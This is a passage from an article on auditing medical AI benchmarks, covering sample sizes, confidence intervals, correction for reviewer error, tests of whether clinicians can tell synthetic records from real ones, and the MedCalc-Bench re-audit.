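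The reviewers of that benchmark also had to tell real dilemmas from false ones. Either of two physicians could reject a case, and the paper lists common reasons for doing so. In some rejected cases, the medical evidence supported one option better than the other. In others, the answer depended on who had the authority to decide for the patient. Others were contrived. When reviewers of ordinary cases disagree, they could similarly ask whether a competent colleague who had read the whole case and knew the guidelines would still choose differently.

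Asking what would end a disagreement also helps identify its cause. If pointing to a line in the record ends it, one reviewer had missed that line. If one more test result would end it, as when a case could be either pneumonia or influenza, the case is incomplete and its writer should add the result. If the reviewers agree on the facts but differ on what counts as "correct", the form needs a clearer threshold. If none of these would settle it, the reference answer should accept both options.

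Two reviewers are too few to find such cases reliably. If 70% of doctors would choose one treatment and 30% another, two randomly chosen doctors will agree 58% of the time, and the case will look uncontroversial. Five will all agree only 17% of the time. Having five reviewers for every case would be expensive. Auditors could instead assign five to a random subset to estimate how common these cases are, and add reviewers for decisions such as drug choice and referral.

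Dropping every disputed case would probably make the benchmark easier. In the study by Prem and colleagues, all six model judges gave the top score for medical accuracy to 79 of the 300 questions. The six models answered 98.3% of these correctly on average, compared with 91.2% of the 232 questions that got the top score from a majority. Four of the six were more likely to give a question the top score if they had answered it correctly. The judges were models, but clinicians may also be more inclined to reject a hard case that they would get wrong.

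## How many cases to review and what error rate that rules out

Reviewers usually read only a fraction of the cases in a benchmark. A factory that tests 50 parts from a delivery of thousands has the same problem, and the mathematics of sampling inspection works equally well for patient cases.

In the AI Hospital audit, 47 of 50 records passed, but a much worse collection could have produced that result by luck. If 10% of the cases in a large benchmark were faulty and reviewers caught every fault, a random sample of 50 would contain five faulty cases on average, but about a quarter of such samples would contain three or fewer. Even if 15% were faulty, about one sample in twenty would contain three or fewer.

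### The margin around a pass rate

A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a share of cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the pass rate in the sample, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. With p = 0.94 and n = 50, the interval runs from 84% to 98%, so between 11 and 82 of the 506 records could be faulty. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 87% to 101%, which starts too high and extends past the maximum possible rate of 100%.

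The interval assumes that every record had the same chance of entering the sample, which wasn't true of AI Hospital. Fan and colleagues drew five records from each of ten departments, although the collection has 180 records from surgery, 153 from internal medicine and only 23 from ear, nose and throat. To get a rate for the whole collection, auditors should multiply each department's fault rate by its share of the records and add up the results.

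The weights can make a large difference. Suppose all three faulty records came from ear, nose and throat. Three out of five is 60%, but the department holds only 4.5% of the records, so the estimated fault rate for the collection would be 2.7%. If all three came from a surgical department with 90 records, the estimate would be 10.7%. Fan and colleagues don't say where the three records came from, so the 6% fault rate in the sample may not hold for the collection. Five records are also too few to judge any one department, because a fault rate of up to 45% remains possible even if all five are sound.

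### When reviewers find no faults

A benchmark can contain faulty cases even if reviewers find none in a sample. If a share f of all cases is faulty, a random sample of n cases contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The zero-fault bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%. For a sample of 50 cases with no faults, the bound is 5.8%. If more than 5.8% of the benchmark's cases were faulty, over 95% of samples of that size would include at least one. Dividing 3 by the number of cases reviewed gives nearly the same bound, in this example 6%.

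Veterinary authorities use this reasoning to certify that a region is free of a cattle disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that no sample can prove that a disease is absent. Authorities therefore choose a low "design prevalence" and calculate how likely their tests would be to miss the disease if it were that common. Benchmark makers can likewise decide before an audit what fault rate would be unacceptable, then look up how many cases they need to review.

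| Fault rate to rule out | Clean cases needed if reviewers catch every fault | Clean cases needed if reviewers catch 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

A plan can also allow for a few faults. If reviewers catch every fault, auditors can rule out a 5% fault rate by finding no faults in 59 cases, at most one in 93, at most two in 124 or at most three in 153. They have to choose one of these plans before they start. If a team finds one fault in its first 59 cases and then reads 34 more to try to meet the 93-case limit, it has had two chances to pass, so its real confidence is below 95%.

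### The size of the benchmark

The numbers in the table apply when the benchmark is much larger than the sample. When the sample is a large share of the benchmark, fewer cases are left unreviewed, so there is less uncertainty. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the width of an interval by roughly √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of cases in the benchmark and n is the number reviewed. For 50 of 506 records the factor is 0.95, so the interval is only about 5% narrower.

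The correction helps when auditors read a large share of the cases. For AI Hospital, 228 clean records would rule out five or more faulty ones, about 1% of the collection, instead of the 299 in the table. For the 14,489 cases in MedCaseReasoning, ruling out 1% would still take about 295. A benchmark nearly 30 times as large needs only about 67 more clean records, so the percentage of cases checked is a poor guide to the error rate an audit can rule out. Makers who don't know the final size because they are still adding cases can safely use the uncorrected number. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European guide to monitoring animal diseases, gives the same advice for populations of unknown size. In its example, the correction lowers the required sample only from 332 to 313.

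Measuring a fault rate precisely takes more cases than ruling out a high one. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives formulas for both. To measure a fault rate near 6% to within two percentage points, auditors would need to review 542 cases from a very large benchmark, or 262 of the 506 cases in AI Hospital.

### More cases or more reviewers

Suppose a team can pay for 250 readings. If five doctors all read the same 50 cases, their verdicts on those cases will be more reliable, but the team learns nothing about any other cases. Even if the panel made no mistakes, 47 passes in 50 would leave the interval for the pass rate at 84% to 98%. If each doctor instead read a different set of 50 cases and 235 of the 250 passed, the interval would be 90% to 96%.

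Let V be the variance from differences between cases and R the variance from reviewers' random slips. With n cases and k readings of each, the variance of the average is (V + R/k)/n. For a fixed total of B = n × k readings, this equals (kV + R)/B, which is smallest when each case is read once (k = 1).

Experiments outside medicine also mostly favour spreading ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared collecting one rating for each of n documents with collecting two for each of half as many, and single ratings gave consistently more stable results. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated annotation budgets on three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. Spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them statistically significant, though the paper warns against treating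 this as a universal rule.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests the opposite. When its statistical model accounted for raters' habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. Toxicity is largely a matter of opinion, so the spread of opinions is part of what such a study measures. Rating toxicity is more like choosing between levofloxacin and doxycycline than checking which lung the X-ray patch is on.

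Reviewers' habits also affect case audits, because a strict reviewer errs in the same direction on every case, and reading more cases doesn't correct the bias. A sensible compromise is to divide most of the cases among several doctors and have all of them read a shared set of about 30.

### Correcting for missed faults

Missed faults also push the result in one direction. If auditors have measured reviewer sensitivity, for example with planted faults, they can correct for it. Reviewers flag some of the truly faulty cases and, by mistake, some of the sound ones:

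observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does step by step, gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If AI Hospital's reviewers caught 60% of faulty records and raised no false alarms, the observed 6% implies a true rate of 10% (0.06/0.60), or about 51 faulty records instead of 30. The interval also widens, from 2–16% to 3–27%.

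False alarms have the opposite effect. With the same sensitivity, the corrected rate is 6.9% if the false-alarm rate is 2%, and zero if it is 6%. Because most cases in a decent benchmark are sound, even rare false alarms can make up a large share of the flagged cases. Auditors who measure sensitivity but not false alarms will therefore tend to overestimate the error rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the reviewer error rates used in it. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted faults, their sensitivity could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, and this alone would put the corrected rate between 7.7% and 15.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the formula to models that grade other models' answers, gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific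 papers, used a more general method. It redrew the sample of papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time and took the middle 95% of the results. Auditors could do the same with cases in a few lines of code.

When the sensitivity is not much higher than the false-alarm rate, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that borrowing error rates from another setting can make this problem worse. One automated grader could barely tell right from wrong answers to biology questions when one model had written them (the two rates differed by 0.09), but did much better with another model's answers (0.38). In this kind of comparison, using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence.

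Error rates borrowed from another study can fail just as badly in a case audit. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16.5% of correct ones. Applying those rates to AI Hospital gives an estimated true fault rate of −31%. The usual practice is to report a negative estimate as zero, but this one shows only that AI Hospital's doctors raised false alarms less often than the people in that experiment. Error rates should come from the same reviewers, using the same form on the same kind of case.

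### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the sample's pass rate directly estimates the pass rate of the whole benchmark. However, the sample can miss rare kinds of case. If 1% of the cases involve children, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none.

A stratified sample avoids this by taking a set number of cases from each group. Auditors can still estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark by weighting the groups by size. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) did this for its own corpus of medical questions and answers, which was built to train models. Two language models screened about 200 items from each of the corpus's four parts, which range from 24,043 to 195,538 items. One of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, flagged 24% of the sampled synthetic patient cases. Those cases come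 from the smallest part, which makes up 4.5% of the corpus, and the weighted rate for the whole corpus was 12.2%.

A risk-based sample concentrates on the cases most likely to be faulty, such as those with a drug allergy or a calculated score. Meletis and colleagues recommend this approach for detecting disease, and it is also the fastest way to find faults to repair. But auditors can't use it to estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark unless they also sample low-risk cases and know how likely each case was to be chosen.

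Suppose a benchmark has 900 ordinary cases and 100 risky ones, and auditors read 50 of each. They find one fault among the ordinary cases and ten among the risky ones. The fault rate in their sample is 11%, but weighting each group by its share of the benchmark gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If they had read only the risky cases, they would have found ten of the eleven faults but could not have estimated the fault rate among the 900 ordinary cases.

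In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) sampled equally from score bands for a different purpose. They tested seven models on clean and harder versions of cases. The harder versions, for example, added irrelevant details or had a patient contradict the laboratory results. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, and two senior clinicians checked its grading by scoring 48 outputs from each model. Half of these outputs came from four bands of an information-extraction score, six from each band. The other half came from four bands of a measure of how often a model abandoned a correct judgment under stress.

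This sampling was reasonable because strong models' scores cluster at the top, so a proportional sample would have contained few poor outputs, where a grader's mistakes matter most. The grader and the clinicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.78 to 0.86 on this artificial mix, but kappa would probably have been lower on the models' ordinary output, where high scores are more common.

The clinicians judged models' outputs, not case records, so these figures give no fault rate for the cases. Auditors could still borrow the design by having a model rate the quality of every case and then reading equal numbers from each quality band. They would have to weight each band's fault rate by the band's size to get a rate for the whole benchmark. When a band had too few outputs, Shen and colleagues took some from the neighbouring band. Auditors who do this need to count each case in the band it came from,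 or the weights will be wrong.

### Reviewing the generator

When a model writes the cases, clinicians can review its instructions instead of, or as well as, the cases. This is attractive for very large collections. MeditronFO includes about 340,000 generated question-and-answer pairs, and reading them all at one a minute would take one person nearly three working years.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed four clinicians draft prompts, with examples of the questions those prompts produced, and asked them to rewrite the prompts. One draft included an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, which the clinicians narrowed because an older drug may be the only one available in places with few resources. They also added requests for more detail about the patient's circumstances and the course of the disease, and removed wording that assumed an American setting. Each of these changes affects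 thousands of cases.

Reviewing the generator can also catch faults that no single case reveals. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that NHS England's data science team built to write all the notes from a patient's hospital stay. At first, GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. Each of those patients is believable alone, so reviewers answering yes/no questions about one case at a time would have passed them all. Poulett and colleagues now draw each patient's allergies at random, according to how common they are in the country, and give them to the model.

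Clinicians' feedback led to other fixes. Some notes gave sepsis as the reason for admission without naming a cause, so the team made the list of admission reasons more specific. Other notes didn't record that anyone had ruled out warning symptoms, so the team added a step that selects the relevant symptoms and tells the model to mention them.

A good prompt doesn't guarantee good cases, because models don't always follow instructions. One MeditronFO prompt called for exactly ten questions from each of 14,192 clinical guidelines. The model wrote 11 to 13 for 30% of the guidelines, fewer than ten for 2%, and none for 71 of them. A model that miscounts that often may also sometimes ignore a medical instruction, and the only way to find out how often is to review a sample of the finished cases.

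One clinician checked 60 MeditronFO items and rejected ten, or 16.7%, with an interval of 9% to 28%. Those items came from an earlier version of the corpus. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then regenerated answers that had been cut short and dropped multiple-choice questions if a model never reached the listed answer in eight attempts.

This filter could miss errors because the model that attempted the questions had also written many of them and could repeat its own mistakes. The model failed to reach the listed answer for about 8% of the questions it had written and about 8% of those with answers from people. The filter therefore doesn't seem to single out the model's mistakes, and it may remove some questions that are correct but hard.

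No clinician measured the fault rate of the final corpus. The two screening models flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of it, but in the earlier 60 items each had found only three of the six factual errors that the clinician found. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to Gemini's 12.2% gives an impossible, negative fault rate. In the earlier items, Gemini had flagged nine of the ten that the clinician rejected, but also 17 of the 50 that the clinician accepted, a false-alarm rate of 34%. That rate must have changed between the two versions, perhaps because the final screen also covered questions that people had written.

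Poulett and colleagues don't report a fault rate either. They have released notes for 70 patients without a clinician's review, and plan a second set that clinicians will check. They also plan a set that may use newer models without further validation. A new model can make different mistakes on the same prompts, so the clinicians' earlier feedback doesn't guarantee the quality of those notes.

Auditors should therefore draw a fresh sample after the last change to the prompts, the model or the filters. For notes like these, they should also spread the sample over as many patients as possible, because if the model gets a patient's diagnosis wrong at the start, dozens of notes may repeat the error. Stevenson's tutorial accounts for such clusters with a design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of notes read per patient and ρ measures how alike notes about the same patient are. If auditors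 read 30 notes from each of ten patients and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so the 300 notes give about as much information as 44 independent ones. Reading one note from each of the 70 patients would estimate the fault rate more precisely with less than a quarter of the work.

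## Asking clinicians to tell generated records from real ones

To check whether generated cases look real, some benchmark makers also give clinicians a discrimination test. The clinicians read an unlabeled mixture of real and generated records and guess where each one came from. If they can't tell the difference, they should be right about half the time. According to *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a systematic review, developers sometimes train a classifier to do the same task and regard 50% accuracy as ideal.

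Comparing accuracy with 50% makes sense only if both kinds of record count equally. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) generated clinical notes in European Portuguese and mixed them with real ones. Each note shown to the medical professionals and students had a 90% chance of being synthetic. Two people judged each of 57 synthetic and 14 real notes. They were right 69% of the time, but calling every note synthetic would have been right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always answering "synthetic" by averaging the share of real notes recognised (43%) and the share of synthetic notes recognised (75%), which gives 59%.

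These raters tended to call notes synthetic, whether the notes were real or generated. Both raters agreed on six of the real notes, and they called four of those synthetic. The real notes were Brazilian, but Lopes and Félix recruited their raters through a Portuguese university. One rater gave Brazilian wording as a reason for calling a real note synthetic.

### The Synthetic Hospital test

Park and colleagues tested Synthetic Hospital, their benchmark built from exam questions, by asking ten physicians to label ten charts as real or synthetic. Five were real charts from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The researchers paired each with a synthetic chart of similar length from the same clinical field, for a patient of the same sex and similar age. Each physician read all ten charts in a random order.

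Of the 100 judgments, 53 were correct, with a 95% interval of 43% to 63%. The physicians recognised 52% of the real charts and 54% of the synthetic ones. One physician got nine out of ten right, but if ten people guessed at random, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of them did that well. Physicians were right 70% of the time when they were completely confident and 52% of the time when they were 80% confident.

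The physicians agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa = −0.05). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the physicians had no consistent cue to rely on. But physicians who clicked at random would also produce a kappa near zero and an accuracy near 50%, so careless reviewers make the synthetic charts look more realistic in this kind of test. Adding a few deliberately crude synthetic charts would help detect this problem, because a reviewer who can't recognise them isn't paying attention or doesn't know what real charts look like.

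### Making the real charts look synthetic

Before the test, a program converted the real charts into Synthetic Hospital's format. It sorted the text into the same sections, spelled out abbreviated laboratory panels, turned vital signs into sentences and cut radiology reports down to their conclusions. De-identification had shifted the dates in the real records and left blanks for doctors' names, so the program moved the dates to between 2020 and 2024 and filled the blanks with invented names. Park and colleagues then removed sections that only one kind of chart could have, such as the social history, which is redacted in MIMIC-IV.

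Converting the charts makes sense because a physician could otherwise identify every real chart by its layout, and the result wouldn't measure whether the medical content looked real. But the conversion means the test compares synthetic charts with real charts that a program has tidied up, while a model at work in a hospital has to read the untidy ones. Park and colleagues also removed the assessment and plan from the real charts, so the physicians didn't see the part of a note where a doctor explains the diagnosis and decides on treatment. The 53% therefore doesn't measure whether the benchmark's clinical reasoning looks real.

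Park and colleagues had converted the charts so that much of their documentation style was the same, so the test can't support their conclusion that the realism comes from clinical content and not from a particular hospital's style. A second group of physicians reading unconverted charts would have shown how much the conversion mattered.

Some differences in style remained. A published example of a converted real note has clipped phrases, abbreviations such as "CP or SOB" (chest pain or shortness of breath) and a misspelling of the type of cancer, while the synthetic example is written in long, complete sentences. The converted note also has "[redacted]" in place of the patient's name and age. Park and colleagues may have added these marks for publication, but if the physicians saw them, they overlooked an almost certain sign of a real chart. Reviewers who knew what to look for might have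 scored well above 53%.

### What an equivalence test would require

A heading in the paper calls the synthetic records "indistinguishable from real", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The physicians' accuracy did not differ significantly from 50%, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. If physicians' true accuracy were 60%, a study with 100 judgments would detect the difference from 50% less than half the time.

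To show that physicians can't tell generated records from real ones, a study needs an equivalence test. The researchers choose a margin, the largest departure from 50% accuracy they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that accuracy is below the upper limit and one to show that it is above the lower limit. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for accuracy has to fit between the limits. The lower limit matters because physicians who reliably mislabel the records can still tell the two kinds apart.

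For 53 correct answers out of 100, the 90% interval runs from 45% to 61%. The table shows whether this result would pass under three different margins. The third column gives the share of charts that physicians would recognise with certainty at each margin's upper limit, if they guessed on all the others. The last column gives the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of passing when physicians are guessing on every chart.

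| Margin | Accuracy must lie within | Share recognised at the upper limit | Does 53 out of 100 pass? | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 45–55% | 10% | No | About 860 |
| 10 points | 40–60% | 20% | No, narrowly | About 215 |
| 15 points | 35–65% | 30% | Yes | About 95 |

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that passes. Elsewhere in their paper, Park and colleagues used equivalence tests with a margin of 0.05 to check whether models' scores changed when a different model wrote the charts. Testing realism with a comparable margin of five points would have required more than eight times as many judgments as they collected.

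*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) is a rare example of a study that set its margin in advance, though in social work rather than medicine. Eight social workers each judged the same three notes and got 15 of 24 answers right (62.5%), within the preset range of 33% to 67%. The paper presents this result as descriptive and doesn't claim that the notes are indistinguishable in general. The result would fail an equivalence test because its 90% interval reaches 77%. Seven of the eight social workers mistook one short synthetic note for a real one, which accounted for most of the errors. If that note had been as easy to identify as the other two, accuracy would have been 88%.

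Synthetic Hospital's result also depends on only a few charts. Each of the five synthetic charts was judged real by at least one physician, but under the zero-fault bound, up to 45% of the benchmark's 1,268 charts could still be so artificial that all ten physicians would recognise them as synthetic. Park and colleagues could have tested a ten-point margin on a broader sample by collecting one judgment on each of 215 charts. If ten physicians instead read every chart, and their verdicts on the same chart were slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), the design effect would be 1.9 and the test would need about 41 charts and 410 judgments.

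### Tests in which clinicians could tell

Clinicians did much better in a study of Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, asked clinicians to write scoring criteria for each test case and to guess whether the case was real. Of their 707 guesses, clinicians were right in 95 of the 110 about synthetic cases (86.4%) and 379 of the 597 about real ones (63.5%). Their balanced accuracy, which gives real and synthetic cases equal weight, was 74.9%, although their overall accuracy was 67.0%, below the 84% they would have scored by calling every case real.

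In the real consultations, people interrupted each other and jumped between topics, and doctors sometimes talked about their own lives. In the synthetic ones, speakers took perfect turns and used polished language. Clinicians also noticed made-up drugs and patient details that differed between the conversation and the chart. An audit should catch those errors, whereas perfect turn-taking is only a matter of style.

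These clinicians may have done better than Park's because they typically spent about 18 minutes on a case, which gave them time to notice oddities. They also read conversations, and natural speech is probably harder to imitate than a chart. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the clinicians' work and employs some of the authors, but it had little to gain from showing that its synthetic cases looked artificial.

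Shah and colleagues argue that synthetic cases don't need to be indistinguishable from real ones as long as they help developers improve the tool. This is reasonable and also applies to benchmarks, since a stilted case can still test whether a model detects a penicillin allergy. Artificiality becomes a problem when it makes the task easier, as it might when a model summarises a conversation in which nobody interrupts or changes the subject.

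Neurologists did better still with letters from epilepsy clinics. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), GPT-5 wrote letters in the style of the British health service, using edited versions of real letters as templates. Two neurologists each read 60 letters, some real and some synthetic. Both recognised every real letter. One mistook 3.3% of the synthetic letters for real ones, and the other mistook 23.3%.

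The neurologists nevertheless found the synthetic letters clinically coherent and generally convincing. They recognized them mostly by style. The letters were too thorough, as if written for an American insurer, mentioned examinations that are unusual at a routine British follow-up, and used the word "per" too often. A reviewer from another country might have missed these signs.

The reviewers' idea of a good record also affects the result. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated patient records from medical reference works rather than from real patients. Four physicians judged 75.0% of real records and 60.7% of generated ones to be written by people. They tended to attribute complete, logical records to people and messy ones to AI, so they mistook a quarter of the real records for AI output. In a separate quality rating, the generated records averaged 4.00 out of 5 for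 completeness and the real ones 3.15. A generator can evidently do well on such a test by writing tidier records than doctors do, even though this makes the records less realistic.

### An early "pass"

Peng, Yang and colleagues made an influential early claim of this kind in *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023). They trained a model called GatorTronGPT partly on clinical notes from the University of Florida, gave it the opening words of 30 real passages and had it continue each one. They then removed the formatting from the real passages, cut them to at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) and mixed them with the generated ones. Two physicians identified 49.2% of the 60 passages correctly.

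Peng and colleagues report that the model passed the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a person. They counted it as a pass if physicians took the model's text for human writing more than 30% of the time. The physicians did so 63% of the time, about as often as they did for real notes. This criterion is very lenient, because a model could pass even if physicians recognised every real note and 69% of the generated ones, a balanced accuracy of about 85%.

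The table compares the results of these tests.

| Material | Real recognised | Generated recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronGPT passages | 62% | 37% | 49% |
| Synthetic Hospital charts | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Patient-Zero records | 75% | 39% | 57% |
| LusoClin notes | 43% | 75% | 59% |
| Hyperscribe consultations | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Epilepsy clinic letters | 100% | 87% (average of two neurologists) | 93% |

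The 2023 model came closest to 50%, while the letters by GPT-5, a much stronger model, were the easiest to recognise. The length and format of the text and the reviewers' familiarity with it probably matter at least as much as the quality of the generator, so these scores can't show which benchmark has the most realistic cases.

### Realistic but wrong, correct but unrealistic

One of the GatorTronGPT passages that both physicians took for human writing describes a woman with a lung nodule. According to the note, a single examination showed both a small and a moderate-sized hiatal hernia, and she avoids fatty food because a scan of her pancreas was normal. Each sentence sounds like a doctor wrote it, but the passage as a whole makes little sense. The physicians told Peng and colleagues that the model's texts generally lacked clinical logic, yet they had rated the generated passages 7.00 out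 of 9 for clinical relevance and consistency, compared with 6.97 for the real ones.

In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), two physicians found many of the generated notes plausible as discharge summaries (the reports hospitals write when patients go home) and generally well organised. But one of the physicians found notes that misclassified drugs, including one that described omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as an antibiotic.

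Clinicians can also find generated records much less believable than real ones. Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, gave GPT-3.5 lists of real patients' diagnoses and procedures and asked it to write a discharge summary for each list. Four clinicians scored ten generated summaries and ten real ones from 1 to 5. The generated summaries scored slightly higher on correctness (4.38 against 4.18 for common conditions, and 4.53 against 4.35 for rare ones). But they averaged 2.25 for whether the hospital stay was believable, against 4.78 for the real ones, and 2.23 against 4.55 for whether they were acceptable for clinical use.

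GPT-3.5 scored well on correctness largely by copying the list it was given. It wrote that a patient had "anaemia, which was unspecified", because the official name of the diagnosis was "Anemia, unspecified". It gave impacted ear wax the same prominence as critical illnesses, and listed the complications of a patient's diabetes without connecting them. The correctness score measured only how accurately a summary described the listed conditions. A summary could score 5 even if its findings would not lead a doctor to those diagnoses, so a benchmark would need a stricter question.

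Falis and colleagues didn't tell the clinicians which summaries were generated, but the clinicians said they could tell. This may have lowered their scores for authenticity, and perhaps for correctness. The summaries were also generated by GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A current model would probably write a more believable hospital stay. The study is still useful because it scored authenticity and correctness separately. An average would have hidden that the generated summaries did better on one and much worse on the other.

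### Checking the labels separately

Park and colleagues accept that realistic charts aren't enough, and they also checked some of Synthetic Hospital's labels. The labels come from a graph of links between diagnoses and findings. In one task, a model summarises a chart for a particular specialist, and the graph determines which findings are relevant. For example, if a patient's kidney disease is linked to heart failure, the kidney results are relevant to a cardiologist.

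Before the team built the graph, a physician listed 119 pairs of related diagnoses that it should link, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The finished graph linked 111 of them (93%), but a physician had added 15 of those links by hand, for pairs that the standard medical terminology did not connect. The added links improve the benchmark but can't show how well the automatic method works. Without them, the graph linked 96 of the 119 pairs (81%).

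The team left the last eight pairs unlinked. One pair is ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and anterior uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. The two often occur together but have no findings in common. A looser rule would have linked such pairs but also created many false links. Nobody has measured how many false links the graph contains, and the score doesn't reflect them, because a graph that linked every diagnosis to every other would have scored 119 out of 119. A false link can stop the scorer from penalising an irrelevant finding, or even make it require one.

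This check also doesn't show whether each patient's reference answer fits the chart. Park and colleagues' example patient, a 58-year-old man, first comes to the hospital with a perforated appendix, but the background a language model wrote for him says that surgeons had already removed his appendix. The stump left after the operation can become inflamed, but this is rare. The reference answer for the imaging task mentions this possibility, while the one for the diagnosis task is simply perforated appendicitis.

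The model was given the diagnoses from all three of his hospital visits before it wrote his background, so it may have put the operation for this illness into his earlier history. This would be hindsight leakage, information that is in a case only because its author knew the final diagnosis. A surgeon asked whether the chart is real could reasonably say yes, because real charts contain errors like this, but if asked whether any findings contradict each other, would probably notice that his appendix had already been removed before this illness.

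Auditors who want to test both correctness and realism should have reviewers answer the questions about correctness before they guess each case's origin, so that a suspicion that a case is artificial doesn't affect the medical verdict. Reviewers should also give a reason for each guess, because a made-up drug is an error that needs correcting, whereas a case with suspiciously polished prose may still have a correct reference answer. The reference answer can also be wrong in a chart that every reviewer takes for real.

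## Audits of benchmarks after release

A wrong reference answer that the first reviewers miss stays in use until somebody checks it again. MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark of medical score calculations, is an unusually well documented example. Its makers released it in 2024 with 1,047 test cases that they had reviewed by hand. Ye and colleagues then re-audited those cases and concluded that more than a quarter of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. (The makers have since replaced about 70% of the test set, so the findings apply to the original version.)

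### The MedCalc-Bench re-audit

Physicians would have needed far too long to recompute every answer, so Ye and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, screen the whole test set. They sent physicians only some of the cases whose answers it flagged.

In the first phase, Gemini audited the existing answers. It received the patient's note, the question, the original answer, and the values and scoring rule behind that answer. It could look up the correct rule on the web and was instructed to flag only clinically meaningful errors. Gemini audited each case five times, and a case counted as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. This threshold was met in 279 cases (26.6%), across 40 of the benchmark's 55 kinds of score.

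In the second phase, Gemini calculated each score from the note and question alone, which kept it from anchoring on the original answer. It could search the web, run calculations, or reply that the score wasn't computable. The team accepted a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced answers for 887 cases and left 160 unresolved. In 220 of the 887, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the new answer was that the score couldn't be computed. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

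Ye and colleagues treat the nearly equal totals from the two phases as a sanity check, though it is a weak one because both phases used the same model. Running Gemini five times per phase reduces the effect of random errors, but if it applies a scoring rule incorrectly, all ten runs may repeat the mistake.

In the third phase, three physicians among the paper's authors recomputed 50 of the 286 disputed cases. They specialise in pediatric intensive care, anesthesiology and radiation oncology, and each case went to one physician with suitable expertise. The physicians didn't see Gemini's answer or the original one. They could consult guidelines, and they could reply that a score wasn't computable. Gemini's answers matched theirs in 37 of the 50 cases (74%, 95% interval 60% to 84%), while the original answers matched in 10 (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%).

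### What the 50 cases represent

Ye and colleagues ranked the cases by how far apart the two answers were and chose the 50 from that ranking, so cases with a correct original answer were unlikely to be selected. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how accurate MedCalc-Bench was.

The paper's claim that "at least" 27.3% of the answers are probably wrong is also too strong. In 10 of the 50 disputed cases that physicians reviewed, the physician's answer matched the original. If the original answers were right at the same rate across all 286 disputed cases, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The share could be lower still, because the physicians reviewed the most extreme disagreements.

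There may be errors outside the 286 cases. No physician checked the 160 unresolved cases or the 601 in which Gemini agreed with the original answer. GPT-4, which had extracted the values for the original answers, and Gemini could have made the same mistake in some of the 601. An appendix to the paper counts all 761 as cases of agreement, although 160 of them had no new answer to compare with the original. Physicians could have recomputed a random sample from each of the three groups, which would have allowed an estimate of errors across the whole test set. An earlier re-examination by other researchers, which included a clinician review, recommended removing only 10.3% of the cases.

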